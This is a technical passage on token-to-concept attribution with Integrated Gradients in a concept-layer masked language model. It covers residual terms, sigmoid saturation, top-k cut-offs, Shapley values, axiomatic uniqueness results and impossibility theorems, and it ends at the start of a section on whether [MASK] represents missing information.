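The split is exact, as it would be for any concept embedding, because the three parts sum to $h$ by definition. A meaningless concept with embedding $(0, -1)$ and activation 0.9 would contribute −0.45, the residual would supply 3.95, and the total would still be 3.5. An exact split is therefore not evidence that the model relies on the concepts. Whether it does depends on training, in which Madsen and colleagues randomly switch off the residual to discourage the model from relying on the residual.

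The effect of an intervention also depends on the residual. Setting the geography activation to 0 lowers the logit by 2.7 only if the residual stays at $(0.2, 1)$. If the software recomputes the residual after the edit, it becomes $(2, 1)$ and the logit returns to 3.5.

### Changing the target

Write $\phi_i(T)$ for the score of token $i$ when the target is $T$. For the activation of concept $c$, the sum over $S$ steps becomes

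$$\phi_i(k_c) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(e_i - m)\cdot\nabla_{e_i^{(s)}}\,k_c$$

The baseline, the interpolation points and the multiplication by $e_i - m$ are the same as before. By completeness, the scores on the joint path add up to the activation on the real input minus the activation on the fully masked input. On the one-token path, each score equals the drop in activation from masking that token. A score of 0.6 for "France" on the joint path means "France" contributes 0.6 to the rise in activation.

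This formula comes from Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a Guide Labs post that appeared before the model's release. They call it input-to-concept attribution and use the [MASK] embedding as the baseline. The later paper by Madsen and colleagues gives the integral only for output logits and uses "concept attribution" to mean splitting the logit into concept contributions.

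The two documents describe different concept layers. Ismail and colleagues' layer has no residual, so the output layer receives only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$ and every part of a logit comes from some concept. Madsen and colleagues retested that design in a smaller model and found that it predicted text markedly worse, so they kept the residual. Neither the post nor the paper specifies whether to use the joint path or the one-token path.

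During training, Madsen and colleagues block gradients from flowing back through the network that computes discovered concepts, so that its auxiliary losses don't change the rest of the model. If attribution code keeps this block in place, the gradient of a discovered concept with respect to every token is exactly zero, and so is every attribution score. Scores that are all exactly zero are therefore a reason to check the code for this block, rather than evidence that the tokens don't affect the concept.

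### A table of tokens and concepts

The token scores for a logit and the token scores for the concepts are closely related, because differentiating and averaging are both linear. Applying them to the split of the logit gives

$$\phi_i(\ell_y) = \sum_c w_{cy}\,\phi_i(k_c) + \phi_i(\rho_y), \qquad \rho_y = \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

where the sum now runs over named and discovered concepts alike. A token's score for the logit is its score for each concept, multiplied by that concept's fixed weight and added up, plus its score for the residual's part.

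Suppose two concepts matter for "Paris" and the residual's part doesn't change. European geography has a weight of 5, and its activation rises from 0.1 on the fully masked prompt to 0.9 on the real one. Legal language has a weight of −2, and its activation falls from 0.3 to 0.2. On the joint path, "France" scores 0.6 for geography and −0.1 for legal language, while "capital" scores 0.2 and 0. In the table below, the number after each arrow is the score or activation multiplied by the weight.

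| | European geography (weight 5) | Legal language (weight −2) | Logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 0.6 → 3.0 | −0.1 → 0.2 | 3.2 |
| "capital" | 0.2 → 1.0 | 0 → 0 | 1.0 |
| Change from fully masked | 0.8 → 4.0 | −0.1 → 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Already there when fully masked | 0.1 → 0.5 | 0.3 → −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Reported concept contribution | 0.9 → 4.5 | 0.2 → −0.4 | 4.1 |

The top two rows connect the lists in the demonstration. "France" raised the logit of "Paris" by 3.2, of which 3.0 came through geography and 0.2 came from making the text look less like legal text.

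Every row adds up exactly for any number of steps, even $S = 1$, provided that all its scores come from the same path and the same state of the text. If a row fails to add up, the code has a bug. The column sums approach the true change in activation only as the steps become finer, so the accuracy of the integration has to be checked with the column sums rather than the rows.

One can use the table with only the few concepts of interest, without computing scores for all 134,928. Subtracting a token's scores for those concepts from its score for the logit gives the combined effect that passed through all the other concepts and the residual.

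### Why the contributions sum to 4.1

The token scores in the example sum to 4.2, and the reported concept contributions sum to 4.1. Both totals are correct. They differ because a concept contribution uses the whole activation, including any already present when the prompt is fully masked, while the token scores cover only the change from that baseline. On the fully masked prompt, the concepts contributed 0.5 and −0.6, a total of −0.1, and 4.1 − (−0.1) = 4.2.

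A sigmoid never outputs exactly zero, so some gap between a concept's activation and the sum of its attributions is unavoidable. Apollo Research's post *Interpretability* describes a similar problem with attribution between a network's hidden layers. A baseline of zero in one layer usually doesn't produce zeros in the next (a sigmoid, for example, turns 0 into 0.5), so the attributions don't sum to the next layer's activations.

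The gap here is only 0.1, but accounting for it reverses the sign. The prompt weakened the legal language concept, which raised the logit for "Paris" by 0.2. The concept's reported contribution is still −0.4, which could be misread as the prompt adding legal language that counted against "Paris". If the activation had fallen to zero, the concept would have had a contribution of zero and dropped out of the ranked list, even though removing it would have added 0.6 to the logit.

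For the same reason, multiplying shares across the two lists gives the wrong figure. Geography contributed 4.5, but 0.5 of that was already there on the fully masked prompt. "France" accounts for three quarters of the rise in geography, so it supplied three quarters of the remaining 4.0, which is 3.0. Multiplying by the full 4.5 would give about 3.4. Subtracting each concept's contribution on the fully masked prompt from its reported contribution makes the two kinds of number match, but requires one more forward pass.

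### The sigmoid's output or its input

A concept has two natural targets, the activation $k_c$ and the number $z_c$ that goes into the sigmoid. They contain the same information about a single text, but the integral gives different scores for them. The slope of the sigmoid is $k_c(1-k_c)$, so

$$\phi_i(k_c) = (e_i - m)\cdot\int_0^1 k_c(1-k_c)\,\nabla_{e_i} z_c\;d\alpha$$

The extra factor is largest, at 0.25, where the activation is 0.5, and close to zero where the activation is near 0 or 1. With $k_c$ as the target, a token's attribution therefore comes mostly from the part of the path where the activation is far from both 0 and 1.

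For an example, let $a$ and $b$ again be the positions of two tokens between [MASK] and their real embeddings, and let

$$z(a,b) = -2 + 4(2a - a^2) + 4b^2$$

On the joint path, $z$ rises steadily from −2 to 6. Each token adds 4 in total, the first mostly early and the second mostly late, so they tie when $z$ is the target. The activation rises from 0.12 to almost 1, mostly early on, so with $k$ as the target the first token scores 0.62 and the second 0.26.

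The table of tokens and concepts requires $k_c$, because the fixed weight multiplies the activation. The input $z_c$ is better for identifying which tokens the model used as evidence for the concept, because it doesn't saturate. A token that moves an activation from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009 to $k_c$ but 2.3 to $z_c$. However, a move from 0.001 to 0.01 also adds 2.3 to $z_c$, even though an activation that small may have no noticeable effect on the output.

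Mask occlusion is less sensitive to this choice because it ranks the tokens in the same order for both targets. The sigmoid always rises with its input, so the token whose masking lowers $z_c$ the most also lowers $k_c$ the most. On the joint path, the order can change, as the example shows.

### Jumps from keeping only the top concepts

The formula for $\hat{k}$ sums over all named concepts, but the working model uses only the strongest few at each position. In its software package, Guide Labs describes the named part as a weighted sum of the "top-k" concept embeddings. Without this limit, the explanation would be unreadable. Even at an average activation of just 0.001, the 101,196 discovered concepts would together amount to about a hundred fully active ones.

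The cut creates a discontinuity. Suppose a concept's activation rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.6 along the path and must reach 0.4 to be included in the list. For the first 60% of the path, the activation that the layer actually uses is 0. It then jumps to 0.4 and climbs to 0.6. The gradients don't include the jump, so the integral gives 0.2, but the true change is 0.6. Taking more integration steps doesn't reduce this completeness gap of 0.4.

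For the logit, this does no harm. While the concept is off the list, its share of $h$ sits in the residual, and at the jump it moves from the residual to the concept. If the concept has a weight of 5 and nothing else affects the logit, the figures are:

| | Score from gradients | True change |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Residual | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The two errors cancel, so checking completeness only for the logit won't reveal that the concept has received a third of the attribution it should. A concept that drops off the list along the path has the opposite error, because the gradient doesn't include its fall to zero either.

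One way around the problem is to use the activation before the cut as the target. This makes the target smooth again, but the scores then refer to a number that the model may have discarded. Another is to use the concepts that make the list on the real input for the entire path. The scores then match the reported contributions, and the residual includes everything else. Mask occlusion needs no change because it compares only the two end points. It equals the one-token integral for continuous targets, but here the two differ, and only occlusion measures the change correctly.

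How often concepts enter or leave the list of kept concepts depends partly on the list's length. Madsen and colleagues report keeping 16 named concepts per position in the main training run of Steerling-8B, and 32 named and 128 discovered concepts in the final training phase of the smaller models in their scaling study. The correct setting for computing scores is the one in the configuration of the model being used. Many sparse autoencoders also produce jumps, because they keep only the top features or zero out any feature below a positive threshold. The older kind, which only replaces negative values with zero, does not.

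### Which position, and how many

A concept has a separate activation at every position in the text, so getting a single number for "the activation of European geography" requires choosing one position or a way of combining the activations at several.

The natural position for explaining the word "Paris" is the one where the model is about to write it, and that position should still hold [MASK]. Madsen and colleagues train the concept activations only at masked positions, just as they do the logits. (In the earlier description by Ismail and colleagues, the concept loss covers all the tokens of a passage.) Feeding the finished text back into the model and reading the activations there is convenient, but the concept loss didn't cover those positions. The result also tends to be uninteresting, because the token most responsible for a sports concept at a position that shows "football" is likely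 to be "football".

For a chunk of several tokens, there are at least three candidates:

- the sum of the activations over the chunk
- the sum of the concept contributions, which Madsen and colleagues use to rank concepts
- the probability that the concept occurs somewhere in the chunk, which they use in training, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$

Attributions based on summed activation and summed contribution can differ for the same token. Suppose the chunk is "Paris" followed by a comma, and the geography concept has a weight of 5 on "Paris" and −2 on the comma. "France" raises the concept's activation by 0.6 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, while "capital" raises it by 0.2 and 0.5. Their summed activation scores are close, at 0.9 for "France" and 0.7 for "capital". Their summed contribution scores are 2.4 for "France" and 0 for "capital", because the effects of "capital" on the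 two output tokens cancel.

The probability that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk depends mostly on the position where its activation is strongest. If the activation is already 0.9 at one position, a token that raises it from 0 to 0.8 at another increases the combined probability only from 0.9 to 0.98. This suits the training labels, which record whether a concept occurs in a chunk but not where. However, a token can strongly affect the activation at half the positions in the chunk and still receive an attribution near zero.

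Summing the activation over the prompt's own positions biases the attribution towards early tokens. In a next-token model, the first of 100 tokens can influence the activation at all 100 positions, while the last can influence only its own. The bias is milder in Steerling-8B, where each token can influence its whole block of 64 tokens and every later block. A high score for an opening word may therefore reflect how many positions it could influence.

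### The cost of a full table

On the joint path, each concept needs its own backward pass at every step, just as each output token does. Attributing 16 concepts with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 800 backward passes, which is feasible for a single word of output. Doing the same for all of Steerling-8B's concepts would take about 6.7 million backward passes.

Mask occlusion takes far less compute. For a prompt of 25 tokens, 26 forward passes give the activations of every concept at every position, which fills in the entire table. Forward-mode differentiation can also reduce the compute for the joint path. It computes how everything in the network responds to a change in one direction, and the direction from [MASK] to a given token stays the same along the whole path. With 25 tokens and 50 steps, 1,250 forward-mode passes cover all the concepts, and each takes roughly twice the compute of a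 forward pass.

Between two hidden layers, though, Integrated Gradients can be faster than removal. In the discussion under the post by Apollo Research, commenters agreed that removing a feature and looking at the result is faster for a single pair of features. But they said that isolating every connection between two layers with $d$ features each would take $d^2$ forward passes by removal, while Integrated Gradients needs a number of passes proportional to $d$.

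### Conductance and attribution between layers

Researchers had combined Integrated Gradients with hidden units well before anyone built a concept layer. Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan proposed conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). It measures how much of an input's score for the output passes through a particular neuron. The path is the usual one, from a baseline input to the real input, and the target is still the model's output. Only the gradient changes, because it now includes just the route through the neuron. With a concept in the place of the neuron, the formula is

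$$(e_i - m)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial k_c}\,\nabla_{e_i}k_c\;d\alpha$$

When a linear output layer follows the concept layer, $\partial \ell_y/\partial k_c$ equals the fixed weight $w_{cy}$ along the whole path, so it can move outside the integral. The conductance is then the weight times the token's score for the concept, which is the weighted entry in the table of tokens and concepts.

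For a unit in the middle of the network, a token's score can't be converted into an effect on the output by multiplying it by a single number. Suppose that the output is $10\min(1, 2k)$, where $k$ is the unit's activation, and that one token raises $k$ from 0 to 0.5 in the first half of the path and another raises it from 0.5 to 1 in the second half. Both tokens score 0.5 for the unit, but their conductances are 10 and 0, because the output stops changing once $k$ reaches 0.5. Placing the concepts last avoids this problem.

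Daniel Lundstrom and colleagues (2022) used the idea in reverse, to find the neurons responsible for a chosen region of an image's attribution map. The equivalent for text is to select a phrase in the prompt, add up its rows in the table and see which concepts have the largest totals.

Apollo Research attribute a feature in one hidden layer to features in an earlier layer, without going back to the input. They integrate along a straight line through the earlier layer's activations. When the input moves in a straight line from [MASK] to the real tokens, those activations generally follow a curve, because the layers in between are nonlinear. The two paths can therefore give different scores for the same pair of features. Apollo Research discuss zero and the average activation over a dataset as baselines, but concede that they have no principled way to choose. A trained [MASK] is a candidate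 baseline at the input, but hidden layers have no equally obvious vector for representing missing information.

To find which features interact strongly in general, rather than on one text, they also average the squared scores and take the square root. Squaring keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, so a token that scores 3 for a concept in one text and −3 in another gets 3 instead of 0. The resulting scores have no sign and no longer satisfy completeness.

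*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) applies Integrated Gradients to sparse autoencoder features. It typically attributes a difference between two outputs, such as "has" and "have", by varying a feature's activation along a path. For a prompt like "The teacher", the path runs between the feature's activation on that prompt and its activation on "The teachers", or zero if there is no contrasting prompt. The part of the hidden state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct is kept as a separate term, which plays the same role as the residual in Steerling-8B. The method scores features rather than tokens, so it covers the link from concept to output. That link requires gradients here because features in the middle of the model, unlike those in a concept layer at the end, have no fixed weights to the output.

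| Construction | Target | What moves | Baseline | What receives a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-to-concept integral | a concept activation | token embeddings | [MASK] | tokens |
| Conductance | the model's output | inputs | a baseline input | neurons, or pairs of input and neuron |
| Layer-to-layer | a feature in a later layer | activations of an earlier layer | zero or average activations | earlier features |
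| Sparse feature circuits | usually a difference between outputs | feature activations | activations on a contrasting prompt, or zero | features |

A contrasting prompt gives a more specific explanation than a [MASK] baseline. It can show why the model wrote "has" and not "have", and tokens that the two prompts share get zero attribution. But someone has to write the second prompt and keep its tokens aligned with the first, which is practical for grammar and much less so for a page of legal text. The token-to-concept integral can use the same kind of baseline. Starting from the embedding of "Germany" instead of [MASK] would show how "France" in particular affects a concept, and the activation of a concept for European geography might then barely change.

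Token scores are a poor substitute for the activation itself for detecting a concept. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* ranks methods by how well their scores separate texts with a concept from texts without it, across 500 concepts and two models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The entry labelled "IG", the usual abbreviation for Integrated Gradients, averages 0.426, while the best method, which compares average activations with and without the concept, reaches 0.942. This is weak evidence against attribution as an explanation, because the scores divide a change in activation among tokens, while detection depends on the activation's overall level. Two texts can both have an activation of 0.9, one because of a single decisive word and the other because thirty words each add a little. A detector that looks for a high-scoring token will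 find the concept only in the first.

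## What the mathematical results establish

Much of Integrated Gradients' reputation rests on a mathematical argument. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would show whether a poor result came from the attribution method, a misbehaving model, or unnatural test inputs. So they started from axioms, which are properties any good method should have, and argued that these lead to Integrated Gradients. Others later found gaps in the argument and closed them by adding conditions. A separate theorem shows that, for some questions about a model, scores with these properties are no better than guesses.

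### The axioms

Write $F$ for the target, $x$ for the real input, $x'$ for the baseline and $\phi_i(F)$ for the score of token $i$.

| Axiom | Requirement | Joint path | One-token path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If $x$ and $x'$ differ only at token $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $\phi_i(F) \neq 0$ | holds | holds |
| Dummy | If $F$ does not depend on token $i$, then $\phi_i(F) = 0$ | holds | holds |
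| Implementation invariance | If $F(z) = G(z)$ for every input $z$, then $\phi_i(F) = \phi_i(G)$ | holds | holds |
| Linearity | $\phi_i(\lambda F + \mu G) = \lambda\,\phi_i(F) + \mu\,\phi_i(G)$ | holds | holds |
| Completeness | $\sum_i \phi_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ | holds | fails |
| Symmetry | If swapping tokens $i$ and $j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $\phi_i(F) = \phi_j(F)$ | holds | holds |

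A token that is solely responsible for a change in the target gets a nonzero score (sensitivity), and a token the target doesn't depend on gets a score of zero (dummy). Scores depend only on what a network computes, not on how its parts are arranged (implementation invariance). If a target is a weighted sum of other targets, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). The scores add up to the total change in the target (completeness). Two identical tokens with interchangeable roles get the same score (symmetry).

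The last column follows because the one-token path gives the same attributions as mask occlusion, and $F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$ is the difference between two values of $F$. Of the listed axioms, the one-token path fails only completeness.

Some attribution methods violate implementation invariance, even though it sounds trivial. For example, suppose one network computes $\max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)$, another computes $\max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)$, and both replace a negative result with 0, so their outputs agree for every input. At $(3, 1)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through a network one layer at a time, give different scores for the two networks.

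Sensitivity and symmetry constrain scores for text only in narrow cases. Sensitivity applies only when all tokens but one equal their baseline. Symmetry applies only if swapping the tokens at two positions never changes the output, which is rare in a model that uses word order.

Completeness requires a stronger condition than the one Sundararajan and colleagues gave. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the example of Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. The paper proves completeness for functions whose steepness is bounded, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. A target such as $\max(a, b)$ fails this last condition on the joint path, because $a$ and $b$ are always equal there and the function has no gradient where $a = b$. The scores are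 then undefined. Smooth targets avoid this problem because they have a gradient everywhere.

### Sharing costs

Economists had studied the same problem as cost sharing. Several participants use a common service whose total cost depends on how much each demands, and that cost must be divided among them. In Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 solution, all demands rise together from zero to their final levels, and each participant pays the cost that their own increases add along the way. This is Integrated Gradients with cost in place of the model's output and zero demand as the baseline.

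In the older Shapley value, the participants arrive one at a time, and each pays what their arrival adds to the cost, averaged over all possible orders. For a prompt, the method starts with [MASK] in every position, reveals whole tokens one by one, and credits each token with the change in the logit, averaged in the same way. With $4a + 6ab$, if "France" comes first, it adds 4 and "capital" then adds 6. If "capital" comes first, it adds nothing and "France" then adds 10. The averages are 7 for "France" and 3 for "capital".

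In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain how the two solutions are related. Each feature's move from baseline to real value can be divided into many small increments, with each increment treated as a separate participant in the Shapley calculation. Each order in which the increments arrive then gives a staircase path from baseline to input. As the increments shrink, the staircases cluster around the diagonal, which is the joint path, and for smooth functions the scores approach those of Integrated Gradients.

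Shapley values of whole tokens can still differ from joint-path scores. Each cell below lists the score of $a$ ("France"), then the score of $b$ ("capital", or "French" in the second row).

| Target | Joint path | Shapley value | One-token path |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4a + 6ab$ | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 10, 6 |
| $10\min(1, a+b)$ | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| $4a + 6a^2b$ | 8, 2 | 7, 3 | 10, 6 |
| $10\min(a, 3b)$ | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |

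In the third row, the joint path divides the term $6a^2b$ in proportion to the exponents, giving 4 to $a$ and 2 to $b$, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, find the proportional split more equitable. In their example, $x_1^{100}x_2$, it gives the first variable 100/101 of the total. This makes sense when the variables are quantities that can be halved, such as a participant's demand in a shared project. But a prompt can't contain half of "France", so the exponents describe only how the model responds to blends of "France" and [MASK].

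The fourth row adapts an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, who consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one division over the other. The joint path gives "capital" a score of zero because "France" is the limiting factor at every point along the path. That zero is misleading for someone who wants to know which words were necessary for the output, since masking "capital" would remove the entire 10. It doesn't violate sensitivity, because the input and the baseline differ in two tokens.

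Sundararajan and colleagues had two practical objections to Shapley values: the number of orders, and the risk that mixtures of input and baseline look like nothing in the training data. With a [MASK] baseline and a masked diffusion model, the second objection applies to Integrated Gradients instead. The mixtures used for Shapley values are then partly masked texts, which the model is trained on, but the blends on the joint path of Integrated Gradients never occur in training.

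Exact Shapley values for 25 tokens need a forward pass for each of the $2^{25}$ ways to mask them, about 34 million. Sampling a few random orders takes far fewer passes, with 24 per order plus two that all orders share. About six orders take as much compute as a 50-step joint path. The scores from any sample of orders add up exactly, but an average over six can be noisy.

### The uniqueness claim and its repair

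Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is unique. They first claimed that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a route from baseline to input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that the straight line is the only route that preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods relies on a theorem by Eric Friedman from the cost-sharing literature. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that the theorem covers only costs that never fall as demands rise, and only shares that are never negative. A logit can fall when the model receives another word, so the theorem doesn't apply. They also show that the claim is false if "path" means a route on which no variable reverses direction, as it does in Friedman's theorem, because methods that use routes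 with reversals satisfy the same four axioms.

The function $4a + 6ab$ shows how bad such a route can be. Revealing "France" adds 4 to the logit, revealing "capital" adds 6, masking "France" again subtracts 10, and masking "capital" again changes nothing. This lap ends back at the baseline, with −6 credited to "France" and +6 to "capital". After two such laps and then the joint path, "France" has a score of −5 and "capital" has a score of 15. These scores sum to 10, as completeness requires, but the score for "France" is negative even though revealing it never lowers the logit.

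Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if $F$ never falls as any variable moves from its baseline to its real value. The methods that satisfy it along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly those that average over one-way paths, on which no variable moves back toward its baseline. They prove this for smooth functions and extend it, under technical conditions, to networks with components such as $\max$. Integrated Gradients uses one such path, and the Shapley value averages over one for each order of the tokens, so both belong to this class.

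The symmetry step also had a gap. Lerma and Lucas observe that symmetry constrains a path only where two variables have the same baseline value and the same input value, and that the path can bend elsewhere. The entries of two embeddings will rarely match in this way, so the axiom barely constrains the path for text.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a variable's unit or zero point changes and the model is adjusted to match. Their example is converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The condition is reasonable for embeddings too, because doubling one entry of every embedding and halving the weights that multiply it leaves the model's output unchanged. The axiom lets us rescale every variable to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input without changing the scores. Symmetry then requires the variables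 to stay equal along the path, so the path is a diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns this diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input.

| Conditions | What they leave |
|---|---|
| Implementation invariance, dummy, linearity, completeness | all path methods, including those with detours, and possibly others |
| Dummy, linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity | averages over one-way paths, including Shapley values |
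| A single one-way path, symmetry, affine scale invariance | Integrated Gradients |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Integrated Gradients |
| Dummy, linearity, completeness, symmetric monotonicity (for smooth functions) | Integrated Gradients |

Proportionality requires each input's score to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, like the payout to investors in a common fund. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the slope of $F$ in one variable is nowhere greater than the slope of $G$ in another, the first variable's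 score for $F$, per unit of change from the baseline, can't exceed the second's for $G$.

The conditions that separate Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value therefore either require a single path or concern the function's behaviour between the end points. In text, the points in between are blends of real words and [MASK], and someone interested only in real words and [MASK] has no reason to care how the function behaves on the blends. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that agreement among several sets of axioms strengthens the case for the straight line, but that the case still depends on assumptions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

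### No axiom selects the baseline

All of these theorems assume a fixed baseline. Suppose the target is the sum of $w \cdot e_i$ over tokens, with $w \cdot e_i$ equal to 3 for "France" and 1 for "capital". With a zero baseline, the tokens score 3 and 1. With a [MASK] embedding $m$ where $w \cdot m = 2$, they score 1 and −1. Both sets of scores satisfy every axiom, but "capital" counts in favour of the output with the zero baseline and against it with the [MASK] baseline.

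Separately from the axioms, Sundararajan and colleagues advise that the baseline should give an output near zero and convey a complete absence of signal. A near-zero output is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and it would still be a poor baseline. Whether [MASK] conveys an absence of signal to a particular model is an empirical question that the axioms cannot settle.

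### The impossibility theorem

Completeness ties an attribution score to the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the real input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can make the score useless for questions about small changes, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would improve the chance of a loan, or whether a model that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark.

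They treat such a question as a choice between two behaviours near the real input, A and B, by someone who sees only the attribution scores. Let $p_A$ be the probability that this person's decision rule correctly answers A, in the worst case over all models that behave like A, and define $p_B$ in the same way. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

$$p_A + p_B \leq 1$$

A coin flip already achieves a sum of 1.

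The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously in a neighbourhood around its real value and that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions with any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood and straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score must come from its own function alone. This is a narrower meaning than in the table of axioms.

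Three functions of one variable show why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the real input is 1.

$$f_1(x) = 2x \qquad f_2(x) = \min(6x,\ 4 - 2x) \qquad f_3(x) = \min(4x,\ 2)$$

Each function is 0 at the baseline and 2 at the real input, so by completeness each gives $x$ a score of 2. Yet between 0.5 and 1.5 the first function rises, the second falls and the third is flat. Someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a slightly larger $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same is true if functions of other features are added, because the score of $x$ still depends only on its own function. The general proof likewise fixes the desired behaviour near the input, then chooses a slope further away that produces the desired score.

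The ordinary gradient at $x = 1$ is 2, −2 and 0 for the three functions, so it answers this question correctly. Mask occlusion doesn't answer it correctly, even though it lacks completeness and so falls outside the theorem as stated. In a sum of separate functions, features don't interact, so occlusion gives the same score of 2 as the joint path.

Attribution methods might work better on real networks than on these constructions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They used five tabular and three image datasets, but no text. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, changed single features by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether attribution scores predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients was close to random guessing in almost all tests, with either of two baselines. Gradients and other local methods did better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well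 on images.

The functions $f_2$ and $f_3$ have only two straight pieces each, so the theorem doesn't depend on very complex models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on attribution to groups of features, understates the theorem by describing it as the unsurprising result that linear models can't capture very complex ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that there are exceptions, such as linear models, where a feature's score determines the effect of any change to it. Otherwise, they recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. This can take many evaluations. In their example of a watermark covering ten pixels, finding out with over 90% reliability whether the model reacts to small changes takes about 20,000.

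### Does training with masks escape it?

The theorem does not cover the question "What would the logit be if [MASK] replaced 'France'?", because that question is about the baseline itself and the theorem covers only neighbourhoods that exclude the baseline. The one-token score gives the exact answer. Querying the model directly also takes little compute here, because each token has only one alternative to try.

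This escape comes from the choice of question, so it would work even for a model that had never seen [MASK]. Mask training makes the altered inputs in-distribution, which Madsen and colleagues call validity. Without mask training, the subtraction is still correct but may show only how the model reacts to an unfamiliar input.

The score does not determine the effect of other changes, such as replacing "France" with "Germany". Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 6 with "France" in the prompt and 0 with [MASK] in its place. Integrated gradients would give "France" a score of 6 whether the logit with "Germany" was 6 or −6. Bilodeau and colleagues expect their proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

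Mask training does narrow the possibilities, at least in the ideal case. In a perfectly trained masked model, the probability of "Paris" with a word masked is the average of its probabilities under every possible filler, weighted by how likely each filler is:

$$p(y \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}) = \sum_v p(v \mid \mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})\; p(y \mid \mathbf{x} \text{ with } v \text{ at position } i)$$

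For example, if "Paris" has a probability of 0.9 with "France" and 0.3 with [MASK], and the model assigns "France" and "Germany" a probability of 0.25 each as fillers for the mask, then "France" accounts for 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 of the 0.3. This leaves 0.075 for all other fillers, so the probability of "Paris" with "Germany" is at most 0.075/0.25 = 0.3, and replacing "France" with "Germany" must lower it. For a filler with a probability of 0.01, the same calculation gives no useful limit. Real models satisfy the equation only approximately, and the argument applies to probabilities rather than logits.

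On the joint path, mask training provides much less protection. Take the function

$$f(a,b) = 4a + 6ab + 60\,a(1-a)\,b$$

Like $4a + 6a^2b$, this function agrees with $4a + 6ab$ on every input made only of real tokens and [MASK], so the training loss is the same for both. But the joint path gives "France" −3 and "capital" 13, although masking "France" would still lower the logit by 10. A coefficient larger than 60 would move the scores further apart, and a negative one would raise the score for "France" and lower the score for "capital", so any two scores that sum to 10 are compatible with the same behaviour on masked text. Trained networks may be much smoother than this, but the training objective doesn't require them to be.

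Madsen and colleagues argue that masked training is enough to make a model "inherently interpretable" for input attribution, because it puts the baseline in-distribution. An in-distribution baseline establishes validity, but their definition also requires the scores to predict the effect of masking, and masked training does not guarantee this for the joint path.

Attribution scores can also be assigned to groups of tokens instead of single tokens. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for group scores. Masking "French" and "France" together is a simple example of treating tokens as a group, but someone still has to decide which tokens belong together.

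*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different impossibility result, which concerns retraining. It shows that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" describes the ranking, not a sum of scores. The proof relies on the existence of equally good models that depend on different features. For example, one training run might produce a model that relies on "French", and another a model that relies on "France". Mask training makes this difference less likely, because both models must also predict well when either word is missing. Two models that fit all partly masked texts equally well would have the same mask occlusion scores and Shapley values, but could still differ on the joint path.

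## Evidence on whether [MASK] represents missing information

The theorems take the baseline as given. Whether [MASK] represents missing information in a particular model depends on how that model learned to process it.

### The argument for a trained baseline

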